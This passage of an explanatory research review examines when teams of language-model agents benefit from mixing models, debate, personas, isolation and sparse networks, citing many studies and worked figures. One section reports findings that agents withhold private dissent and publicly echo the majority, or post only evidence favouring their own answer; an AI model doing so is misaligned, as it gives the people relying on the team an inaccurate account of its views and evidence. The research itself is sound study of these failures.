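A researcher could accurately report a large gain, a modest gain or a loss from the same experiment, depending on the comparison. The last comparison is the most useful to a designer who already knows which model is best, because both teams generate six answers before merging them. An answer GPT-4 prefers may not be accurate, so Li and colleagues also used tests with right answers.

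The researchers tried 13 mixtures of six answers each, drawn from three small models, one good at general knowledge, one at code and one at mathematics. The same general-purpose model merged the answers each time.

| Test | Specialist answering once | Best of the 13 mixtures | Six merged answers from the specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 66.2% | 68.9% | 69.0% |
| Reasoning about code | 49.5% | 47.0% | 50.8% |
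| Mathematics | 69.6% | 67.6% | 68.4% |

On code and mathematics, even the best mixture scored lower than a single answer from the specialist in that subject. On mathematics, merging the specialist's answers also lowered the score, perhaps because the model that merged them was weaker at mathematics than the specialist. When the specialist did the merging, the score was 69.8%.

Li and colleagues explain these results as a trade-off between quality and diversity. In more than 200 experiments, merged answers improved with both the quality and the variety of the original answers. But quality had the stronger effect, and adding different models usually lowered it. The best results came from sets of answers with high quality and fairly low variety. Repeated answers from one model already vary somewhat, with no loss of quality, so adding a weaker model helps only if it contributes a lot of new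 information.

Self-MoA had an advantage in this experiment because the right specialist for each test was known, and a designer may not know it. Li and colleagues also built a task that mixed the three subjects, so no single model was best at all of it. Two of the mixed teams beat Self-MoA on this task, but only by 0.17 and 0.35 points. The models in these experiments are now old, but Chen's results with newer ones agree. Mixing lost when the members were unequal and won narrowly when they were similar.

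### Debates between different models

The case for mixing models is stronger in research on debate, where agents read one another's answers and reply. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?*, tested five debate methods with four models on nine sets of questions. All the agents in each debate ran on the same model.

None of the five methods beat chain-of-thought (asking one model to reason step by step) in more than 20% of the 36 combinations of model and test. Debate did even worse against self-consistency, in which one model answers several times and the most common answer is chosen. On a general-knowledge test, for example, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini scored 80.7% with chain-of-thought, 82.1% with self-consistency and 74.7% with the original debate method. There were exceptions, especially in mathematics. Debate also usually beat a model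 that wasn't asked to reason. Earlier researchers often used that comparison, which helps explain why they were more enthusiastic.

Zhang and colleagues suspected that copies of one model can learn too little from one another, so they changed the debate procedure to have each agent pick a model at random from a varied set whenever it answers. This improved all the debate methods they tried. In the title of a later version of their paper, which begins *Stop Overvaluing Multi-Agent Debate*, they also urge researchers to embrace differences between models.

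That is good evidence that debate among different models works better than debate among copies. But debate among copies had already done worse than methods that use less compute, so doing better than it is a weak test. Random selection changes the quality of a team as well as its variety, because an agent that was running on a weak model will sometimes run on a stronger one.

Wu, Li and Li (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, varied teams' strength and mix of models separately, at least in part. Their agents solved puzzles in which they had to work out each player's role from what the players said. Each player was a knight, who always tells the truth, a knave, who always lies, or a spy, who may do either. The agents discussed one player at a time, had a chance to revise their answers, and then voted on each role.

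The strength of the models mattered most. Teams of three strong models did best, a team of three copies of a weak model did badly whatever the procedure, and mixtures of strong and weak models came in between. Three different strong models did somewhat better than three copies of one strong model, GPT-5 nano. Wu and colleagues attribute this to diversity, but the mixed team replaced two of the copies with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini, which may simply be better at these puzzles. Their finding that bigger teams were more accurate has a similar problem, because they enlarged the team by adding the strongest agent.

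Weak members did little to correct the others. Gemini 2.5 Flash agents that began a round in a wrong majority ended it with the right answer 34.4% of the time, and GPT-5 mini agents did so 30.0% of the time. For Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a weaker model, the rate was as low as 3.6% in one of the teams. A weak member adds a different opinion at the start of a discussion but tends to abandon it if the majority disagrees, whether or not the majority is right.

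After adjusting for the agents' initial accuracy, Wu and colleagues found that final answers were more accurate on puzzles that began without a clear majority. This is some support for the idea that early disagreement is useful. But more disagreement doesn't always lead agents to reconsider. In Qian's debates on political and social questions, agents with hostile instructions said they leaned towards disagreeing in 43.7% of replies when paired with a different company's model, and in 12.0% when paired with a copy of themselves. They changed their answers at almost the same rate, 4.8% of the time in mixed pairs and 4.1% among copies. Judging a team by how much its members argue would therefore overestimate the effect of mixing models.

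### When mixing pays

Put side by side, these results conflict less than the titles of the papers suggest.

| Study | Quality of the mixed team | How it combines answers | What it competes with | Result for the mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, trios | Unequal | Vote | Best member | 2 to 10 points worse |
| Chen, similar models | Roughly similar | Combined answers | Repeated answers from the best model | About 2.7 points better |
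| Li and colleagues | Unequal | One model merges the answers | Repeated answers from the best model | 6.6 points worse |
| Zhang and colleagues | Random choice from a varied set | Debate | Debate among copies | Better |
| Wu and colleagues | All strong | Debate, then a vote | Debate among copies of a strong model | Somewhat better |

Mixing different models gives worse results than using the best of them when the models are unequal in quality, but it helps when they are close in quality or when the alternative is a debate among copies of one model. Li and colleagues advise against mixing and Zhang and colleagues recommend it, but their advice is compatible because a debate among different models could be better than a debate among copies and still be worse than merging several answers from the best model.

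The benefit of mixing models probably also depends on the task. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* reports that earlier research on groups found diversity matters more than skill for estimating a quantity, but less than skill for difficult technical or mathematical problems. This is plausible because errors in estimates can cancel out, while combining several wrong proofs doesn't produce a correct one. Much of the evidence on language models comes from mathematics, code and logic puzzles, so it may understate how well mixing would work for estimates, such as how high a river rose.

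Being able to check answers matters even more. If a team of programming agents can run each program against reliable tests, a weak member does little harm, because the team discards that member's failures and keeps its rare successes. This resembles the ring, where an agent moves only if the new point is higher. In Chen's programming test, a perfect check would have raised accuracy from 82.5% to 92.1%. Without a check, variety still gives a team more right answers to choose from, but the team can't tell which ones are right.

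A designer may also not know which model is best. Chen used graded questions to identify the best model, as did Li and colleagues, but an organisation with a new kind of task may have no graded questions. A mixed team then avoids relying entirely on a model that turns out to be bad at the job. Preparing a few dozen graded questions might be more useful, because they would show which models are too weak to include.

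Mixing different models also does little to reduce shared error when every model reads the same faulty source, or when agents adopt one another's mistakes, as they did on Ganesh and colleagues' hiring panel.

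## Whether roles, isolation and protected dissent help

When agents adopt one another's mistakes, the designer can change the procedure without replacing the models. The charity could rewrite its fact-checkers' instructions, stop them from talking to one another or have one of them search the archives. A ministry, which can seldom replace its whole staff, can also change its procedures, and Sunstein proposed several reforms of this kind in *Group Judgments*.

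### Sunstein's reforms

Most of the reforms aim to get people to say what they know, and one does this by addressing the fear of disapproval. In experiments on hidden profiles, people who first did a task that called for critical thinking disclosed far more of what only they knew than people who first did one that called for getting along. For agents, the closest equivalent is an instruction. Telling GPT-4.1 agents to share everything they knew improved their results on Li, Naito and Shirado's hidden profiles, but the groups still failed more than half the time.

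The Delphi method also tries to remove social pressure. People give anonymous estimates, see a summary of everyone's answers and revise their own over several rounds, and a facilitator combines the results. Sunstein reports that it has beaten open discussion in several settings, though open discussion did better on general-knowledge questions. Many AI discussions already work much like this. Shu's judges saw one another's verdicts without names and still became almost unanimous after one round. Sunstein warned that people also give way because they treat what others say as evidence, and that anonymity does little to prevent this.

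For that problem, he suggests rewarding people when the group is right. Hung and Plott tried this in the urn game. Each player gained $2 if the majority guessed correctly and lost $2 if it didn't, regardless of their own guess. Under this rule, 92% of announcements matched the colour the player had drawn, and there were far fewer cascades. If nine people always announced the colour they drew, their majority would be right about 86% of the time, compared with 80% for people late in a cascade. Payments wouldn't motivate AI agents, but a designer can tell them that the team's accuracy matters more than agreement.

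Sunstein also recommends telling the group who knows what. In one experiment, each of three people had extra information about a different murder suspect. Groups paid more attention to facts that only one member held when they knew which member was the expert on each suspect, but such roles have a modest effect on hidden profiles. Li, Naito and Shirado found that telling agents only that others might hold different facts helped less than telling them to share everything.

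A devil's advocate can object without risking disapproval, because objecting is the job. But Sunstein found no conclusive evidence that appointing one helps outside experiments, and genuine dissent helps groups much more. Listeners discount objections they know to be insincere, and the advocate has little reason to persist. In the experiments by Fadel and colleagues, the order-balanced debate that preserved variety included an appointed advocate, but the questions debated had no right answers.

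He also advises leaders to speak late, so that others don't just follow them. Software can make the opposite mistake by presenting one agent first. When Bertalanič and Fortuna listed each agent's colleagues in order of stated confidence, agents tended to favour the one listed first.

Sunstein's most ambitious proposal is an information market, in which people bet on a question and the price reflects their combined judgement. People profit by using what they know, and they can look for more information before they bet. Such markets correctly predicted all eight major Oscar winners in 2005. However, they need enough traders, and copies of one model that have read the same documents would all offer the same price. Someone must also be able to settle the bets. This works for forecasts, because the answer eventually becomes known, but a charity could settle a bet on the flood's date only if it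 had another way to find the date, in which case it wouldn't need the market.

### Personas and rank

A persona adds variety and takes only a few lines of instructions. Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, compared groups of five agents with citizens' assemblies, in which ordinary people discuss a public question. The agents discussed topics from twelve real assemblies. Before and after each discussion, they rated statements about the topic and ranked policies, as the human participants had done. Flechtner measured diversity as the average distance between two members' answers.

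Agents without personas started at about 6.5 on this measure, compared with 18.8 for people. Groups that mixed models from different companies reached only about 9.5. Flechtner had turned off the models' randomness, which tends to make copies of one model respond similarly, but that doesn't explain why the mixed groups were only about half as diverse as people.

In a smaller test, Flechtner sorted the assemblies' real participants into five clusters by how they had rated the statements, and gave each agent the values of one cluster. Across 60 discussions on three topics with two models, starting diversity rose from about 7.5 to 27.7. Personas can therefore produce clearly distinct views, at least in answers to a survey. Diversity exceeded the human level, perhaps because each agent came from a different cluster, while many people in an assembly share one.

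The added variety did not make the discussions more useful by Flechtner's main measure, the Deliberative Reason Index. The index checks whether people who agree about the considerations also agree about the policies, and people who disagree about one also disagree about the other. For each pair of members, it takes the correlation between their ratings of the statements and the correlation between their rankings of the policies, and finds the gap between the two:

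index = 1 − 2 × (average gap over all pairs).

If the correlation is 0.6 between two people's ratings and 0.2 between their rankings, the gap is 0.4 and the index for that pair is 0.2. Discussion raised the index by 0.099 in the human assemblies. In the groups with personas it fell by 0.058, which could be chance. The agents' agreement about the considerations rose by 0.066, but their agreement about the policies did not rise. People discussing the same topics came to agree more about both, with the larger increase on the policies.

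Flechtner concludes that agents tend to change their considerations to fit their preferences. The figures show only that one kind of agreement rose and the other didn't, so the preferences may not have changed. The sample is also small, at sixty discussions, and Flechtner treats the test as diagnostic.

None of these topics has a right answer, so the study can't show whether personas reduce shared error. They may not, because if the base model has learned the wrong date for a flood, the sceptical editor and the local historian have both learned it. Bertalanič and Fortuna expect personas to change agents' style but leave their errors as correlated as before, though they call their argument speculative.

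Personas can also make agents more alike. In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) had groups of agents write research proposals on 20 topics, with 1,000 proposals for each set-up. They measured variety with the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct ideas a set contains. Ten near-identical proposals would score close to 1, and ten unrelated ones close to 10.

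Groups of agents playing early-career researchers with no leader had the highest score, 8.08, and groups playing experts from different fields had the lowest, 4.65. The experts' proposals received somewhat better marks, 8.50 out of 10 compared with 7.88, but the same model that wrote most of the proposals also gave the marks. Sunstein's experts helped their groups because each had information the others lacked, whereas instructing an agent to act as a biologist doesn't give it any information about biology that the other agents lack.

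Groups led by a senior expert produced tightly clustered proposals, but proposals from groups with no roles were almost as tightly clustered. Chen and colleagues blame authority for much of the lost variety. They found that senior personas produced more variety than junior ones when all the agents talked as equals, and they conclude that expertise does harm only in combination with hierarchy. But this doesn't explain why groups with neither expertise nor hierarchy produced so little variety.

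### Keeping agents apart

The simplest way to stop agents from copying one another is to stop them from communicating. Bertalanič and Fortuna compared discussion with what they call isolated self-correction. In both, ten copies of a small model answered a question, revised their answers twice and voted. In discussion, each agent read the other nine agents' answers before revising, while in isolated self-correction it saw only its own. The table also gives the accuracy of a single first answer. It reports token use, where tokens are the words and fragments of words that a model reads and writes.

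| Model and subject | One answer | Separate revision | Discussion | Tokens, separate | Tokens, discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, mathematics | 26% | 61% | 59% | 5,396 | 18,240 |
| Ministral, mathematics | 25% | 48% | 21% | 10,707 | 23,816 |
| Llama, mathematics | 20% | 41% | 39% | 5,335 | 17,809 |
| Qwen, science and logic | 57% | 67% | 61% | 6,170 | 17,401 |
| Ministral, science and logic | 54% | 65% | 62% | 12,831 | 28,631 |
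| Llama, science and logic | 46% | 48% | 45% | 7,009 | 18,723 |

Separate revision did better than discussion in every comparison, although the differences for Llama are small enough to be due to chance. It also cost only 30% to 45% as much. Comparing discussion only with a single answer would suggest that discussion more than doubled Qwen's accuracy in mathematics, but Qwen did at least as well with separate revision.

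Discussion takes more compute almost entirely because the agents read more. In mathematics, Qwen's agents wrote about as much with discussion as without it, but they read five times as much. Each of the ten agents reads messages from the nine others, so the team reads 90 messages per round. A single agent allowed to write ten times as much as usual did about as well as the discussing team, with a fraction of the compute.

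Bertalanič and Fortuna attribute much of Ministral's apparent collapse in mathematics to a limit of 350 tokens per answer. After reading the other agents' work, Ministral's agents often reached the limit before giving an answer. The researchers raised the limit for the science and logic questions, where Ministral lost only about three points.

Discussion also made it more common for every agent in a team to be wrong. After the last round in mathematics, all the Qwen agents in a team were wrong on 35.5% of problems when they had discussed their answers, and on 29.7% when they had revised them separately. The other two models also had a higher all-wrong rate after discussion. Even a perfect judge of the final answers would therefore have done better with agents that revised separately.

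The models in this experiment are small and the discussions had no structure, so better models or procedures might reverse the result. A short trial with a larger Qwen model gives little reason to expect that, since its agents adopted the most common answer 95.4% of the time. Isolation also has limits. Separate agents can't solve a hidden profile, because no agent holds all the facts, and five copies working alone can still find the same website.

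### Fewer connections

A designer can also let agents talk but limit who hears from whom. The best-known argument for this comes from the philosophy of science. In *The communication structure of epistemic communities*, Zollman (2007) simulated scientists who learn from their own experiments and their colleagues', and found that a community can be more reliable when its members know less about one another's results, though it takes longer to reach the right answer.

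The scientists in *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (2018) face a bandit problem, named after the slot machine. They choose repeatedly between two options, one of which succeeds half the time and the other slightly more often. They tend to use whichever they currently think is better, and trying one gives them no information about the other. If the better option has a run of bad luck and everyone hears about it, they may all give up on it, and then nobody produces the results that would correct the mistake.

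Suppose six clinics each give ten patients a new treatment that works 55% of the time, while the old one works 50% of the time. A clinic drops the new treatment if it succeeds in fewer than half the cases the clinic knows about. If the clinics share all their results, the chance that all six drop the better treatment after the first round is about 18%. If they share nothing, each clinic has a 26% chance of dropping it, but the chance that all six do so is about one in 3,000. At least one clinic is almost certainly still using it, and can persuade the others later if they have some contact.

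That advantage depends on details such as how many patients each clinic treats. If each clinic treated 100 patients, the chance that all six would drop the better treatment after sharing everything would be about 0.6%, and keeping them apart would mostly waste time. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2015), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, varied the settings of Zollman's model and related ones and found that the benefit of fewer connections was not robust. They went further in the preprint's abstract, calling reduced contact "a robustly poor recommendation", but left that phrase out of the published abstract.

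The survey *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (2026) reports that moderately sparse networks work best for language models. Agents need enough links to combine what they know, but with too many, every error reaches everyone. The effect of a network may also depend on its members' strategy for learning from others, as it did in work by Barkoczi and Galesic cited in *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (2026).

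Keeping some of the scientists in Zollman's model out of touch helps because they run new experiments in every round. Agents that only discuss a question produce no new results, so less contact may only slow the copying. When Bertalanič and Fortuna let each Qwen agent read two colleagues instead of nine, agents adopted the most common answer nearly as often (in mathematics, 69% of the time instead of 73%). Accuracy was never higher than when agents revised their answers separately.

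The case for separating agents is stronger when the goal is a variety of ideas. Chen and colleagues found that groups started with the most varied ideas when everyone wrote down ideas alone before the discussion, a procedure called the nominal group technique. Groups divided into smaller subgroups regained variety partway through and kept criticising one another's ideas for longer. The procedures ranked the same with GPT-5.1, but in a less controlled comparison, subgroups seemed to reduce the variety of ideas from o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model.

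Increasing a group from three agents to seven added very little variety, raising the Vendi score only from about 3.1 to 3.3. Ideas within a discussion became slightly more varied over the rounds, but different discussions ended with similar proposals, so someone who watched only one could easily overestimate the variety across the whole set.

### Making dissent visible

Protecting dissent helps only if somebody privately disagrees. Mansuri and colleagues tested how often agents hide disagreement and how much this harms the team's decisions. Five copies of a model had to choose the stronger of two job candidates. A shared briefing listed three points for the weaker candidate and one for the stronger. Most agents also had private notes with two points for the stronger candidate and one for the weaker, so they saw the weaker candidate ahead by four to three. In some tasks, up to three agents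 had notes that put the stronger candidate ahead. The five agents' combined notes always favoured the stronger candidate.

The agents published their choices over three rounds. In a separate query, each agent also gave an answer that nobody else would see. The researchers counted an agent as withholding dissent if its last private answer differed from the majority's and it then published the majority's answer.

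They also built a simple model of when a team that is nearly all wrong can recover. Let c be the rate at which agents withhold dissent, and a the chance that an agent that withholds also adopts the majority's answer privately. Let γ measure how much more often open disagreement leads agents to the right answer than away from it. In each round, the share of agents with the right answer is multiplied by

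1 − ca + (1 − c)γ.

The right answer spreads if this is above 1, which requires c to be below a critical rate:

c* = γ / (γ + a).

With γ = 0.6 and a = 0.5, the critical rate of withheld dissent is about 55%. The correct minority grows by 27% a round if agents withhold dissent 30% of the time, and shrinks by 17% a round if they withhold it 70% of the time. If γ is zero or negative, open disagreement does not lead agents towards the truth, so the correct minority does not grow even if agents never withhold dissent.

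Mansuri and colleagues tested nine models on 120 of these tasks under different instructions. Telling agents that a lone correct dissent was worth more than agreement reduced withholding, and telling them to value cohesion increased it. Discussion improved accuracy most in teams furthest below their critical rate or closest to it. The pattern also held on HiddenBench and on a set of medical diagnoses, but was unclear on questions that required combining facts from several documents.

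Models that reason at length before answering withheld less than the others, but candour was not enough to bring them below their critical rates under any instruction, because they also adopted the majority's answer privately. Turning their reasoning off, or down as far as the software allowed, increased the gain from discussion in all six models tested.

These results are correlations, so the researchers also controlled withholding directly in four models. When the software replaced every public answer with the majority's, discussion brought almost no gain. This was almost guaranteed, because the team's score depended on the public answers that the software had overwritten. In a more informative test, the software published every agent's private answer, and only GPT-4o-mini's teams gained more from discussion. The other three models were already publishing their private answers, so there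 was no hidden dissent to protect.

The word "withholding" may also be inaccurate for some agents. The measure compares an agent's public answer with its private answer from the previous round, so an agent that changed its mind after reading good evidence counts as hiding its view. Mansuri and colleagues also acknowledge that a private answer may not be what the model "really" believes.

Whether agents shared the decisive facts mattered more in these tasks. Teams almost never chose correctly until their shared notes contained enough evidence to settle the question, so the reasoning models' selective posting hurt their results. An agent that favoured the weaker candidate would post its one point for that candidate and withhold its two points for the other. Asking agents whether they disagree would not reveal those points, because an agent can agree with the majority while holding evidence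 against it. A designer would do better to require agents to post their evidence, particularly any that counts against their own answer.

### Bringing in outside evidence

Even a perfectly candid discussion can only work with what its members bring to it. Shin (2026), in *The Reasoning Trap*, makes this precise with a result from information theory called the data processing inequality. Let E be the evidence and O(t) the agents' answers after round t. If the agents write each round's answers using only the answers from the round before, then on average

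I(E; O(t + 1)) ≤ I(E; O(t)).

I stands for mutual information, which measures how much one thing reveals about another. It is often measured in bits. One bit is enough to answer a yes-or-no question with even odds. Passing the evidence along can lose information about it, as in a game of Chinese whispers, but can't add any.

The same rule limits what a team can learn about the world. Suppose the charity wants to know whether the flood came before or after 1950, and the two possibilities are equally likely at the start.

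| What the team has | Information about the answer |
|---|---|
| One web page that is right 80% of the time | 0.28 bits |
| A summary that reverses the page's answer 10% of the time | 0.17 bits |
| The page and an exact copy of it | 0.28 bits |
| The page and an independent record that is also right 80% of the time | 0.46 bits |

Shin had models check scientific and general claims against documents to test how well the evidence supported their discussions. One debate method kept 88% of the accuracy models had without debate, but its score for how well the documents supported its reasoning fell by 43%. With a majority vote, that score fell to 1.7% of its original level, probably because a vote gives a verdict with hardly any reasons to check. The score recovered to 98% with Shin's procedure, which made agents return to the documents as they reasoned. Human raters barely agreed on which reasoning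 was faithful to the evidence, so their judgments are little help in checking this score.

The inequality applies only to closed discussions. Many teams give every agent access to the original documents throughout, so a detail that drops out in one round can return in the next. The inequality also allows one agent to learn what another knows. In a hidden profile, each member can gain a great deal of information from talking, even though the team as a whole gains none.

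Having information is different from being able to use it. The number 1,591 determines its factors, yet most people need to do some arithmetic to find that they are 37 and 43. Reasoning adds no information in the mathematical sense, but it can turn a wrong answer into a right one. Qwen's isolated agents more than doubled the accuracy of a single answer on mathematics problems by revising and voting, without consulting anything new.

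The fact-checkers could gain from reasoning too. Suppose one file says that the flood destroyed the old bridge, and another says that the new bridge opened in 1937. A good discussion might show that these facts together rule out 1953 as the year of the flood. But discussion alone could not establish from those files that the year was 1935, so someone would have to check the parish records.

Testing a program only reveals what its code already determines, but the computer that runs the test doesn't share the agents' misreadings. Timing also matters. In Shu's experiment, an outside test could change the panel's verdict before the judges talked, but not afterwards.

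Returning to the evidence doesn't help when the evidence is wrong. Agents that followed Shin's procedure but could read only the local-history website would report 1953, and their answer would be faithful to the source.
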